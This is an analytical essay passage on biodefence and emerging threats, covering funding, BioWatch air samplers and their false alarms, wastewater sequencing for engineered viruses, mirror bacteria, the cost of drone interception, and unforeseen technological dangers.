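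Places that can't afford barriers are harder to protect, as in the earlier example of rich and poor districts. Lamps that cost thousands of dollars a year per room will reach hospitals and offices in rich countries long before they reach crowded buses and markets in poorer ones.

Masks, filters and lamps also narrow an attacker's choice of disease, but they mainly protect against germs in the air and on surfaces, so some options remain. Cleaning the air in buildings would not fully address the dangers of mirror bacteria, for instance.

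### Who pays

Governments have so far put most of their pandemic preparation money into medicines. More than two-thirds of the funds requested in an American pandemic plan that Esvelt examined were for biomedicine, which he considers the part a capable attacker could most easily defeat. SFist, citing the New York Times, reported in April 2026 that the Trump administration had scaled back some biodefence funding and oversight, and that important federal posts remained empty.

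The Bipartisan Commission's July update makes AI the sixteenth priority of its Apollo Program for Biodefense, a plan for American biodefence technology that it first published in 2021. The Commission calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance, treatments, tracing the source of an attack and checking DNA orders, and in secure facilities for testing dangerous models. It says the United States has "woefully underinvested" in such testing. But it doesn't say how much to invest, and it has no money of its own to invest. The AI priority doesn't cover masks and cleaner air, which are among the fifteen earlier priorities.

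Hindustan Times reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will try to speed up research on disease and vaccines and stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon. Companies whose models could help an attacker are paying for part of the defence, which partly answers Nielsen's worry about public goods. But the lab may have to criticise these two companies, which could provide up to two-thirds of its money.

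Start-ups are also entering the field. The founders of one, Radical Numerics, say its model can recognise both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire. A company like this can sell to hospitals and armies, but selling protection against a rare catastrophe to everyone else is harder because they may never see any benefit.

The expected losses would justify much more spending. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates the average economic risk from natural viral outbreaks in Europe at about €45 billion a year, excluding laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. On that estimate, a programme costing €5 billion a year would pay for itself if it prevented one-ninth of the loss. But the losses mostly fall in a few years, while the programme needs funding every year, and a finance minister who cuts it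 will usually have left office before the next pandemic.

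## Sensors that watch for attacks: BioWatch and wastewater sequencing

Unlike filters that are already running, vaccines, isolation and most masks have to wait for a warning. The people in Buterin's 2042 story get such warnings early. The United States has run a network of germ sensors for more than twenty years, and researchers have estimated what it would take to find an engineered virus in sewage. The network's record and these estimates are the best available guide to how early warnings come and how often they are right.

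### Air samplers in American cities

In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores, which infected 22 people and killed five of them. The US government responded with BioWatch, a network of air samplers meant to detect a release of germs before its victims fall ill. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) installed the first samplers in 20 metropolitan areas in 2003, within 80 days of the president announcing the programme, and extended it to more than 30 areas in 2005. *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, put the network at about 600 samplers and its annual budget at nearly $87 million, or about $145,000 per sampler.

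Each sampler draws air through a filter. A worker collects the filter, usually once a day, and takes it to a public health laboratory, where technicians use PCR, which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. They run one test for each of five germs. If any test is positive, they run several more for other parts of the same germ's DNA, and they declare an alarm only if those are positive too.

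Sampling takes up to 24 hours, transport up to four and testing up to eight, so an alarm comes 12 to 36 hours after the germ reaches the sampler. How much that delay matters depends on the disease. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows by only about 40% in 36 hours. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so nearly everyone who will fall ill has already breathed it in by the time the alarm comes, and the warning helps only if doctors can give them antibiotics before symptoms start.

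BioWatch can find only the germs on its list, so it would miss a newly designed virus.

Between 2003 and 2014 the network raised 149 alarms, and GAO found that none came from an attack or a threat to public health. Most came from a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever. It lives naturally in the environment, but scientists had no reason to check how common it was before BioWatch. DHS officials had insisted that these were not false positives, because the system had detected something real. *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) describes health authorities deciding to disregard alerts, sometimes after hours of tense deliberation.

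In 2011 and 2012 DHS adopted a stricter threshold and new tests, including some that distinguish the dangerous bacterium from its relatives. The network then had no alarms through 2014. At the earlier rate it would have had about 30. However, a stricter threshold generally makes a test more likely to miss a real germ. DHS officials said the network could detect an attack big enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found that the department had never set the performance requirements needed to check this. Nobody can release live anthrax in a city, so tests of the network used sealed chambers and harmless substitutes.

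### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a country has 10,000 sensors, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on any day. On average there is one false alarm a day, or about 3,650 in ten years. If one real attack happens each decade and the sensors never miss, about 1 alarm in 3,650 is real.

This is called the base-rate problem. When an event is very rare, most alarms are false, even from an accurate detector. The false alarm rate in the example is realistic. About 600 BioWatch samplers running for 12 years would collect about 2.6 million daily samples, so 149 false alarms is roughly one per 18,000 samples. For half of all alarms to be real, each of the 10,000 sensors would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 36 million per day.

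A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 100, about 37 false alarms remain each decade, and 1 alarm in 38 is real. But BioWatch had a second round of testing, and the harmless bacterium also tested positive in that round. DHS fixed the problem with tests that looked for different DNA, after years of alarms had shown what was causing it.

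An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. If a real attack would cause 10,000 casualties and 1 alarm in 3,650 is real, the expected toll is about 2.7 casualties per alarm. That justifies sending a technician to collect another sample, but not closing an airport or giving antibiotics to a million people.

An alarm is more likely to be correct once a disease is spreading. Suppose a million people in a city each use a pocket tester daily, again with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. When ten people have the virus, the testers produce ten correct alarms and about 100 false ones. When 10,000 people have it, about 99% of alarms are correct. Pocket testers are therefore much better at helping people through a known outbreak, as they do in Buterin's story, than at discovering one.

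### Twenty years of attempted replacements

DHS began work in 2003 on a sampler that would test the air automatically and report within six hours. It cancelled the plan in April 2014, after testing difficulties and an analysis that DHS believed showed the benefits did not justify the cost. In 2018 it ended another upgrade, which according to GAO offered no cost-effective improvement.

The next attempt, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), was to combine sensors with machine learning. GAO's *Biodefense* warned that BD21's technologies were still at an early stage, and that the sensors proposed for an earlier upgrade could not distinguish pollen or dust from dangerous germs. The news site HSToday reports that the technology BD21 was to rely on had detected material simulating smallpox and similar viruses in only 8 of 168 attempts. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement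 Program on Hold* reports that DHS later paused BD21 until it had assessed what the programme could do.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense recommended closing BioWatch unless reliable technology could replace it. According to HSToday, the commission reasoned that patients arriving at hospitals would probably reveal an attack before the samplers did.

BioWatch survives partly for political reasons. Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, recalls that a contractor once offered a more expensive, improved version, but DHS lacked the means to test it properly. Congress held back money for improvements, and nobody wanted to be blamed for shutting down a system that might one day catch a real attack. He also thinks critics focus too much on detectors, which are only one part of preparing for an attack.

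The network was still growing in 2026. In July, St. Charles County, Missouri, agreed to add at least three samplers, whose filters county workers will collect by hand every day. DHS's *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026) offered about $10 million in grants to some 20 local partners. Meanwhile, Congress broke up the DHS office that had run BioWatch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026), Congress moved an $84 million Biological Support Program, which may include BioWatch, to the disaster agency FEMA. It moved the centre that combines data on disease to DHS headquarters, and the administration's 2027 budget request would move that centre again, to the agency responsible for cybersecurity.

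DHS says it will now invest heavily in biosurveillance. In FedScoop's *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026), a senior official mentions about 16 detection technologies on trial in the New York subway, and the department may add test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. AI may help such devices tell germs from dust. But DHS has already spent two decades trying to get a machine that does a small part of what Buterin's pocket testers do, and some of the obstacles were budgets and testing rather than science.

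### Reading everything in the sewage

Unlike PCR, metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so in principle it can detect a germ nobody has seen before. SecureBio, the non-profit that helped analyse the novices' chatbot conversations, runs a project called the Nucleic Acid Observatory to work out whether sequencing city sewage could give an affordable warning of a pandemic.

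Laboratory staff extract the genetic material from a sewage sample, and a sequencing machine reads billions of short fragments. Most come from bacteria and other harmless sources, so the software has to pick out the few that matter. It can look for a sequence whose share of the sample keeps doubling from week to week, as a spreading virus would, or for signs that someone has altered a known virus.

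In 2024 the observatory's researchers built a system for detecting altered viruses. If an attacker inserts new material into a known virus, some fragments will begin with letters that match the original and continue with others that do not. The software flags the junction where the match ends for a person to examine. Fragments can also join by accident in the laboratory, but the same accidental junction rarely occurs twice, so the researchers required at least two sightings. They tried the system on 35 billion pairs of reads (one from each end of a fragment) from sewage collected between December 2023 and April 2024.

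| Sightings required | Junctions flagged for a person to check |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 12,000 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 |

Of the 14 flags, eight were accidental joins between common gut viruses and bacteria, and five came from gaps in the reference databases. The last was correctly identified as engineered. It was a harmless tool derived from HIV that laboratories use to insert genes into cells. The base-rate problem applies here too, though a false alarm takes only a few minutes of an expert's time and nobody has to close a station. The number of flags also depends on the laboratory. A second set of 25 billion read pairs, from California, produced 64 flags, many of them from a different kind of laboratory error.

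The researchers withheld their code because an attacker could use it to design a virus that the software would miss. They hoped to fix these weaknesses and publish a later version. For now, withholding the code conflicts with Buterin's wish for monitoring tools open to governments and hobbyists alike. Their method also can't recognise a virus with no known relative, and they had not yet tuned it for bacteria or tested it by adding altered viruses to real samples.

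### What sensitivity costs

The researchers estimated that if 1% of a city's people caught Covid in one week, about one in 7.7 million read pairs from its wastewater would come from the virus. In computer simulations with 35 viruses, the software flagged only 1.2% of the reads from altered viruses, mainly because few fragments include a junction. At that rate, it would flag about one read pair in 640 million. The largest sequencing run available at the time produced 25 billion read pairs, so the software would flag about 39 of them in a week when 1% of people caught the virus, and about two when 0.05% did.

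The researchers simulated a growing outbreak with one such run a week, which costs about $1.5 million a year. In the median simulation, an alert came after 0.2% of people in the monitored areas had caught the virus. In one simulation in ten, the alert came only after 0.5% or more had caught it. A smaller weekly run cost 40% less but doubled the median to 0.4%.

If the monitored areas were typical of the United States, 0.2% would be about 680,000 people. Half the population is 250 times as many, or about eight doublings. Sensitivity rises almost in proportion to the amount of sequencing, so spending ten times as much would lower the threshold to about 0.02%, or 68,000 people, and leave about eleven doublings. The table shows how much time these doublings give defenders if the outbreak grows at a steady rate.

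| Time for cases to double | Time left after an alert at 0.2% | Time left after an alert at 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 24 days | 34 days |
| 7 days | 56 days | 79 days |
| 14 days | 112 days | 158 days |
| 6 months | 4 years | 5.6 years |

With a 100-day vaccine, only the outbreaks in the bottom two rows leave enough time to protect half the population. For a virus that doubles every three days, the alert is mostly useful for introducing masks, cleaner air and isolation. Ten times as much sequencing would bring that alert forward by ten days, which could still be worth the money, since BioWatch's 2015 budget would pay for 58 such sequencing programmes.

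Several of these assumptions favour the defender. A virus that began outside the monitored cities and reached them two doublings late would have infected nearly 0.8% of people elsewhere by the time of the alert, leaving six doublings there. Covid may also be unusually easy to find in sewage. The Nucleic Acid Observatory compared sixteen human viruses in data from four earlier sewage studies. It made reasonably precise estimates for nine, and the share of reads they produced when 1% of people had them varied about a million-fold. Three others did not appear in the data. If an engineered virus left 100 times less material in sewage than Covid does, the $1.5 million system would sound the alert when about 20% of people had caught it. If it left 1,000 times less, the alert would probably never come.

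For such viruses, researchers could sequence pooled samples from people instead, as the observatory had started to do. Falling sequencing prices also help. The observatory assumed $8,000 per billion read pairs in its report, but a biologist who commented on it had recently paid $1,300.

In September 2026 DHS opened a competition for AI that can find threats in environmental sequencing data, with prizes of up to $999,990 in total, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (2026). One year of the weekly sequencing described above would cost more than that. Entrants have to explain their results, state how confident they are and pass a final test on data they haven't seen. In November DHS chose eight finalists and awarded each up to $10,000, as Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026) reports. DHS acknowledged there that traditional detection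 is not enough when attackers can design threats on a computer.

### Slow and silent diseases

Sewage sequencing probably wouldn't have detected Covid before the doctors in Wuhan did. By one estimate, between 2,500 and 6,100 of the city's 11 million people had caught it by 18 January 2020, ten days after scientists identified the virus. That is at most 0.06%, below the 0.2% at which the sequencing system would raise an alert. People with severe pneumonia go to hospital, and their doctors notice when the usual tests find nothing.

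A disease that causes no symptoms for months or years can spread widely before doctors notice it. HIV had reached several continents before they recognised AIDS in 1981. If someone designed a virus to spread like Covid and kill like HIV, most of the population could catch it before anybody became ill, so an alert when 0.2% had caught it would be very valuable. This is the strongest argument for paying for sequencing every week of every year, though sequencing adds little against a disease that fills hospitals within a fortnight.

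A slow disease also gives defenders more time. If cases double every six months, an alert at 0.2% leaves four years. But a virus that spreads through blood and sex, as HIV does, may leave so little in sewage that the alert comes much later than 0.2%, or not at all.

Silent diseases make it harder for officials to act on an alarm, because they would have to ask for expensive precautions when nobody was sick and the only evidence was a genetic sequence that an expert considered suspicious. Health authorities that learned to discount BioWatch's alarms might well discount this one too.

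### After the alarm

Somebody first has to confirm the alert. For a suspicious sequence in sewage, laboratory staff would test stored samples from earlier weeks, piece together the rest of the genome and design a PCR test for it. Doctors would then have to find infected people and learn whether the virus harms them. Only then could a government tell the public what to do.

Time taken by these steps reduces the warning time. If an outbreak were doubling every three days, officials who argued about it for ten days would lose all the time gained by a tenfold increase in sequencing. A city may therefore gain more by preparing the tests, legal powers and announcements in advance than by buying better sensors.

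GAO likewise said that the number of lives faster air samplers would save depended on how fast others responded, which was largely outside DHS's control. Each BioWatch area has a committee of health officials, emergency services and others who decide what an alarm means. According to a contributor to The Hill who supported the DHS office's work, Seattle officials said their committee was the only place where public health and public safety leaders met regularly. The contributor also credits that group with detecting the first Covid case in the United States. If that is right, the meetings may have been more useful than BioWatch's samplers, which could not recognise the disease.

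An attacker could also set off the sensors on purpose every few weeks until city officials learned to ignore them. The defenders' best protection is a first response, such as taking a second sample, that is cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times.

### Watching germs or watching people

Technicians test BioWatch filters only for germs, so the results don't show who breathed the air. Sewage from a city of a million people is also close to anonymous, although it contains human DNA and traces of drugs that another agency might want to study. But sampling smaller groups makes early detection easier. One infected person is 0.5% of a building with 200 residents and 0.0001% of the city, so a virus is far easier to find in the building's drain. A positive result there narrows the source to 200 people, and perhaps to one family.

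Phones and pocket testers collect data directly from individuals, and promises about how that data will be used can change. Singapore's government first said it would use its Covid contact-tracing records only to trace contacts. In January 2021 it confirmed that the police could also use them in criminal investigations.

Buterin's story relies on cryptography so that nobody has to trust such promises, and the basic methods already exist. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the results of the 2020 census. The cryptocurrency Zcash has used zero-knowledge proofs since 2016 to check payments without revealing the amounts. During Covid, Apple and Google built a system that had phones exchange random codes, which changed every few minutes, and each phone calculated whether its owner had been near an infected person. They later added a way for health agencies to collect statistics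 from these phones, using random noise and cryptographic checks.

Noise makes a weak signal harder to detect. Suppose each person's tester sends the health agency the true result half the time and a random "yes" or "no" the other half. Nobody can conclude much from one person's "yes", because a quarter of healthy people also send it. In a city of a million where nobody has the virus, the agency should receive about 250,000 of them, with chance variation of about 430. If 0.2% of people have the virus, it should receive about 1,000 more, which stands out. In a town of 10,000, the same 0.2% adds only ten to an expected 2,500 that varies by about 43, so the agency can't detect the outbreak.

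The agency could also reveal the town's outbreak by collecting the true results and adding a little noise to the total, but people would then have to trust the agency with the raw data. Other cryptographic methods avoid this by splitting each answer among several computers, which work out the total together without any of them seeing an individual's result. These methods protect people as long as the computers' operators do not collude.

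These protections therefore partly exist already, before the sensors they are meant to protect. Although a zero-knowledge proof can establish that a report came from a genuine tester and that the software handled it correctly, without revealing whose it was, it can't establish that the tester sampled the air its owner was breathing.

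## Mirror bacteria, small armed drones and dangers not yet known

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin left mirror life and mosquito-sized killer drones out of his biological argument, partly because he found it "intuitively much more clear how to symmetrically defend against them". He did not describe that defence, but he probably meant that defenders would use the same kind of technology as attackers, with drones to bring down drones and mirror-image medicines to kill mirror-image bacteria. The biologists who have studied mirror bacteria most closely think this defence would fail against them.

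### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. Enzymes and immune cells recognise other molecules largely by shape, so they often cannot act on the mirror form, just as a right hand does not fit a left glove. For example, people can taste left-handed glucose but cannot digest it (The Straits Times, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*).

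Chemists already make individual mirror molecules. Some could become good medicines, because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made of such molecules. None exists, and evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule in a cell at once.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows them to be safe (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some of them had hoped to make such bacteria one day, and most were sceptical of the danger at first.

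They argue that a mirror bacterium might multiply unchecked inside the body because it could evade the immune system. Bacteria constantly get in through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. It recognises them using molecules that fit the bacteria's own, and it cuts up their proteins to alert the cells that make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium would also not need the adaptations that most germs need to infect a particular species, so it might infect people, farm animals, wild animals and plants alike.

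Outside the body, viruses that infect bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them, and most antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not harm them. Adamala and colleagues compare mirror bacteria to an invasive species with few natural predators, and say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

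Experiments support the claim about mirror proteins, but no one has observed how an immune system responds to a whole mirror cell. The ecological claims are inferences from how predators and viruses normally work.

### Whether one could survive in the wild

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks a mirror bacterium would compete and survive poorly. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he also doubted the value of raising an alarm so long before any threat exists. Adamala and colleagues accept part of his point, because much of the food in nature is left- or right-handed and a mirror bacterium could use less of it than an ordinary one could.

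The disagreement is about whether slower growth outweighs safety from predators. Suppose an ordinary soil bacterium multiplies by 30% a day while predators, viruses and rivals kill the same share, so its numbers stay level. A mirror version that multiplied by only 10% a day but lost 3% would still increase by about 7% a day and double in ten days. If it multiplied by less than 3% a day, it would die out, and Ellington would be right. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones because no mirror bacterium exists.

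In September 2025 the US National Academies held a two-day workshop on the subject. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record a wide range of views and no consensus. One participant said that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking. Another suggested that natural barriers might stop anyone from getting as far as a self-replicating organism. A third thought it too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. Ellington, who took part, raised the possibility of a red line at one particular step towards a mirror cell. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit whose advisers come from the group that wrote the warning, had requested the workshop, but the speakers did not all share its view.

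Immunologists can safely test some of these doubts by exposing animals or lab-grown tissue to agreed mirror molecules and measuring the immune response. Adamala and colleagues support such work, provided that it doesn't involve making a mirror bacterium or its key components. Whether mirror bacteria could survive in soil and rivers is harder to test, since a direct test would require making one. The sceptics may well be right, but a mistaken ban on mirror bacteria would do little harm, because chemists can make the useful mirror molecules without them.

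### Why a matching defence falls short

Adamala and colleagues considered mirror antibiotics, mirror viruses that would attack mirror bacteria, and crops that resist infection, which seem to be the kinds of defence Buterin had in mind. They expected these to protect only a fraction of what was at risk. The main obstacle is deployment, since an antibiotic might save a patient in hospital but nobody could deliver it to every forest, river and wild animal. The bacteria would also evolve as they spread.

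An epidemic confined to people shrinks when effective R falls below 1. A bacterium that can grow in soil can persist without a host, so no level of coverage would eliminate it. If a treatment kills 99.9% of the mirror bacteria in a field and the survivors double every ten days, as in the example above, their numbers recover in about 100 days. Farmers would have to treat every field several times a year, and the bacteria would keep returning from untreated land.

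The sensors in the previous section would not help much either. PCR and ordinary sequencing depend on enzymes that copy and read natural DNA but do not work on its mirror form. A laboratory could sequence a city's sewage every week and still miss mirror bacteria, so researchers would need to develop new detection methods.

Safety features built into the bacterium would not solve the problem. Scientists could make it depend on a nutrient not found in nature, so that it would die outside the laboratory. But it might evolve a way around the restriction, and Adamala and colleagues think that someone who had the bacterium could remove the restriction fairly easily.

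This leaves prevention, which RAND calls "the only reliable defense" in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published in July 2026. According to a Homeland Security News Wire summary with the same title, the researchers warn that containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Defence is cheap until somebody makes the organism, because it consists mostly of not funding the work, but afterwards no known amount of spending would provide full protection.

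### How far off it is, and what governments have decided

In 2024 Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years, and Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that most experts give about the same. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who also signed the warning, told Harvard Magazine, though, that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work. Finishing would be much harder, and the warning says it would take large investments and major technical advances. But if AI speeds up biology as much as *AI 2027* supposes, a forecast based on the usual pace of research could be many years too late.

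Funders' views have changed quickly. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million for research aimed at designing and building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. After the warning, more than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund the creation of mirror organisms, the news aggregator Particle News reports. Scientists met again in Manchester in 2025, according to Nautilus, and in Singapore in September 2026, according to kz24.news' Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

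The firmest decision so far came on 20 July 2026 with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal money for experiments that make germs more dangerous. A footnote puts the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November, along with complaints from infectious-disease specialists that the wider restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

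The policy leaves gaps. According to another footnote, Congress would have to pass a law to stop all such research, including privately funded work. Purely computational research stays legal unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. AI systems are most likely to help with this kind of research, although the White House science office is to set up a group to monitor it.

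A funding rule in one country also does not bind other countries. Suppose 20 governments, companies or laboratories could make a mirror bacterium, and each had a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one would succeed within a year is about 18%. If agreements cut each one's chance to 0.1%, the risk falls to about 2% a year but still adds up to about 18% over a decade. RAND's researchers therefore want the United States to begin with China and to work in the open, since secrecy would make each side suspect the other. They also list reasons someone might go ahead anyway, including the belief that mirror life could be a controllable weapon.

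Buterin's preference for protecting people over pursuing attackers gives little guidance here, because restraint works only if someone can identify those attempting the dangerous work and persuade or force them to stop.

### What it costs to stop a drone

Buterin's hope for a matching defence is more plausible for drones, since armies already use drones to shoot down other drones. Recent wars show how much the cost of defence relative to attack depends on what the defender fires. In December 2023 Politico reported that American warships in the Red Sea were firing missiles that cost up to $2.1 million each at drones that cost Yemen's Houthi movement about $2,000, a ratio of roughly 1,000 to 1. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that each long-range Shahed drone Russia used in Ukraine cost about $35,000. A new Patriot interceptor costs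 about $4 million, more than 100 times as much.

Neither pair of prices shows who is winning. It makes sense to fire a $2 million missile to protect a $2 billion warship, and Ukraine tries to save its Patriots for ballistic missiles, which little else can stop. Most drones also never reach their targets, and if defenders stop nine out of ten Shaheds, each hit costs Russia $350,000 instead of $35,000. The price of a Patriot still matters because Russia can launch hundreds of drones in a night, and no country could fire hundreds of Patriots at them every night for long.

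Cheaper interceptors have changed the cost ratio. By 2025 Ukrainian companies were making small, fast interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each. If one costs $5,000 and hits its target one time in three, bringing down a Shahed takes about $15,000 worth of interceptors, less than half the price of the Shahed. Radar and trained crews add to this cost, but Buterin's intuition looks right here, and the most effective defence uses drones, as the attack does.

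The cost ratio turns against the defender again when the attacking drone gets smaller. In Ukraine, pilots on both sides wear video goggles and steer explosive quadcopters, which cost roughly $500, into single vehicles and people. An interceptor that costs ten times as much is a poor defence against them. Soldiers have relied on nets and on jamming the radio link between the pilot and the drone. Russia and then Ukraine responded with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, so jamming does not affect them. A drone that chose its own target would need neither a link nor a pilot, and the need for a pilot for each drone currently limits how many can fly at once.

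### Mosquito-sized weapons

No government has publicly shown a mosquito-sized drone that can kill. *Slaughterbots*, a short film released in 2017 by campaigners against such weapons, popularised the idea of swarms of tiny autonomous armed drones, but the drones it showed were palm-sized. Soldiers in many countries carry the Black Hornet, a drone helicopter about as long as a hand that flies for some 25 minutes, but it only takes pictures. In 2025 Chinese state television showed a prototype about the size of a mosquito, also meant for reconnaissance. Autonomy is further along than miniaturisation. In 2021 UN investigators reported that Turkish-made drones in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator, though they did not establish that one had killed anybody that way.

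Physics limits the smallest machines. Shrinking a drone to a tenth of its length leaves it with roughly a thousandth of the volume and so about a thousandth of the battery. In 2019, researchers at Harvard flew an insect-sized robot without a power cable, but the flight lasted less than a second and relied on bright lamps for power. A light breeze could also carry a mosquito-sized drone away. Better batteries would help, and *AI 2027* assumes a great deal of progress by 2029, but such a weapon would probably still have a short range.

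Small size also helps the attacker, because defenders can see a small drone only from close by. Suppose one defensive post can detect and stop drones within 5 kilometres. About 10 posts would cover a city of 800 square kilometres. If smaller drones cut that distance to 500 metres, the city would need about 1,000 posts, and at 50 metres it would need about 100,000. A power station or a parliament could still have its own post, but protecting everybody else would take a network far denser than any country has built.

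Guarding the border would not replace such a network. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at bomber bases, some of which were thousands of kilometres from the front.

People on foot are the hardest to protect from drones. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone operators had hunted civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region, killing almost 150, and that this was a crime against humanity. Residents could stay indoors, and the authorities hung nets over some streets, but people still had to fetch food and get to hospital. Fine window screens and closed doors would be cheap and fairly effective against mosquito-sized drones, but a drone operator could wait until someone walked to work. Partial protection works better against a virus. A filter that protects someone for 90% of the day removes most of their risk of infection, because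 exposure is not timed for the hours when they are unprotected.

In practice, protecting ordinary people would therefore include making attacks rarer, through controls on who can buy such weapons and a good chance of catching whoever launches them, both of which again rely on pursuit.

### Dangers nobody has named

Scientists could describe mirror bacteria and tiny drones before anyone had made them, but Nielsen is more concerned about dangers that no one foresees. In *Which Future?* (2026) he uses the example of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would do nothing, but it produced tritium, which fuelled the explosion. The unexpected extra energy was about 600 times that of the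 Hiroshima bomb. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation, and the number of deaths is still in dispute.

Eight years earlier, physicists had checked whether a hydrogen bomb might set fire to the nitrogen in the air and end almost all life, and had correctly concluded that it would not. Nielsen writes that he is glad they made their mistake about the lithium rather than about the nitrogen. Able scientists had studied the device directly and still did not foresee what it could do.

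Castle Bravo is an imperfect example, because its designers knew they were building a terrible weapon and were wrong only about its size. Nielsen's other cases fit his point better. The inventors of leaded petrol, asbestos products and the gases that damaged the ozone layer meant to help people, and the harm took years to recognise. It was serious but slow enough for governments to act. Nielsen fears a discovery whose harm is both unexpected and fast, and he thinks superintelligent AI would make such a discovery more likely, because it could find hidden threats ten or a hundred times faster than people have.

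His argument depends on AI speeding up discovery more than defence, which often needs laws, building work and public agreement that come more slowly. Suppose the world discovers one serious new threat every ten years and takes five years to build a defence against it. People are then exposed about half the time. If discovery becomes ten times faster and defence does not, there are on average five open threats at once. If discovery is ten times faster but each defence takes only one year, there is on average one. Someone who trusts AI to speed up defence as much as discovery can accept everything else Nielsen says and remain fairly calm.

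Nielsen's earlier *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) argues that whether a discovery is a recipe for ruin depends partly on existing defences. A germ that would destroy one population is harmless to another that is immune, and long-range missiles would have posed a different threat if a working shield had come first. But Nielsen thinks there may be "dominant" recipes, which no defence could stop. His extreme example is a cheap method of making a large black hole on Earth, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He takes self-replicating machines more seriously, because life has transformed the planet before, when early microbes added oxygen to the air.

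He admits that he cannot prove such recipes exist. Publishing a detailed recipe would be dangerous, and any recipe that a person can already describe is not one that only a superintelligence could find. These reasons are fair, but they also mean that a lack of examples could never be evidence against his claim.

The main reply is that people can defend themselves without knowing what is coming. Nielsen makes the best case for this. In 2014, Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, or about $940 each, on things like alarms, sprinklers and slow-burning materials. They made buildings safer instead of trying to make matches safe, which also protects them against fires that start in ways nobody has thought of. Nielsen also notes, crediting the researcher Carl Shulman, that high-containment laboratory space costs only a few times as much per square foot as property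 in San Francisco. If biological disasters became common, rich countries could afford to make ordinary buildings much safer.

Mirror bacteria offer a test of this reply, because hardly anyone planned for them when designing the defences in the earlier sections.

| Defence | Against mirror bacteria | Against small drones |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters and ultraviolet lamps | Should remove them from indoor air, but not from soil, food or wounds | No help |
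| Vaccines and most antibiotics | Probably little help | No help |
| Sequencing of sewage | Would probably miss them | No help |
| Verified software | No help | Stops an attacker from taking over the defenders' drones |
| Stored food and local power | Buys time if harvests fail | Keeps homes running if drones hit the power grid |

Crude defences do best because they do not have to recognise a germ. Ultraviolet light, for example, should damage mirror DNA as much as natural DNA. That favours spending on filters and food stores over faster vaccines, at least as insurance against unexpected dangers. But even crude defences could not stop a danger that killed crops and forests.

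A margin for error is another crude defence, as Castle Bravo illustrates. The crew of the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon* fell ill from the fallout even though the boat was outside the danger zone that the United States had declared. A much larger zone, with the nearby islands evacuated, would have protected the crew and the islanders without anyone having to understand lithium-7.

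## Threats from states, companies and AI systems that hold the defences

The Castle Bravo nuclear test exposed Marshall Islanders to fallout. The United States, which set off the bomb, was also responsible for their safety because it administered their territory for the United Nations. Most of the defences in the earlier sections are meant for dangers from outside, such as a terrorist, a criminal or a foreign army. But somebody has to run many of these defences, and people may need protection from that operator too.

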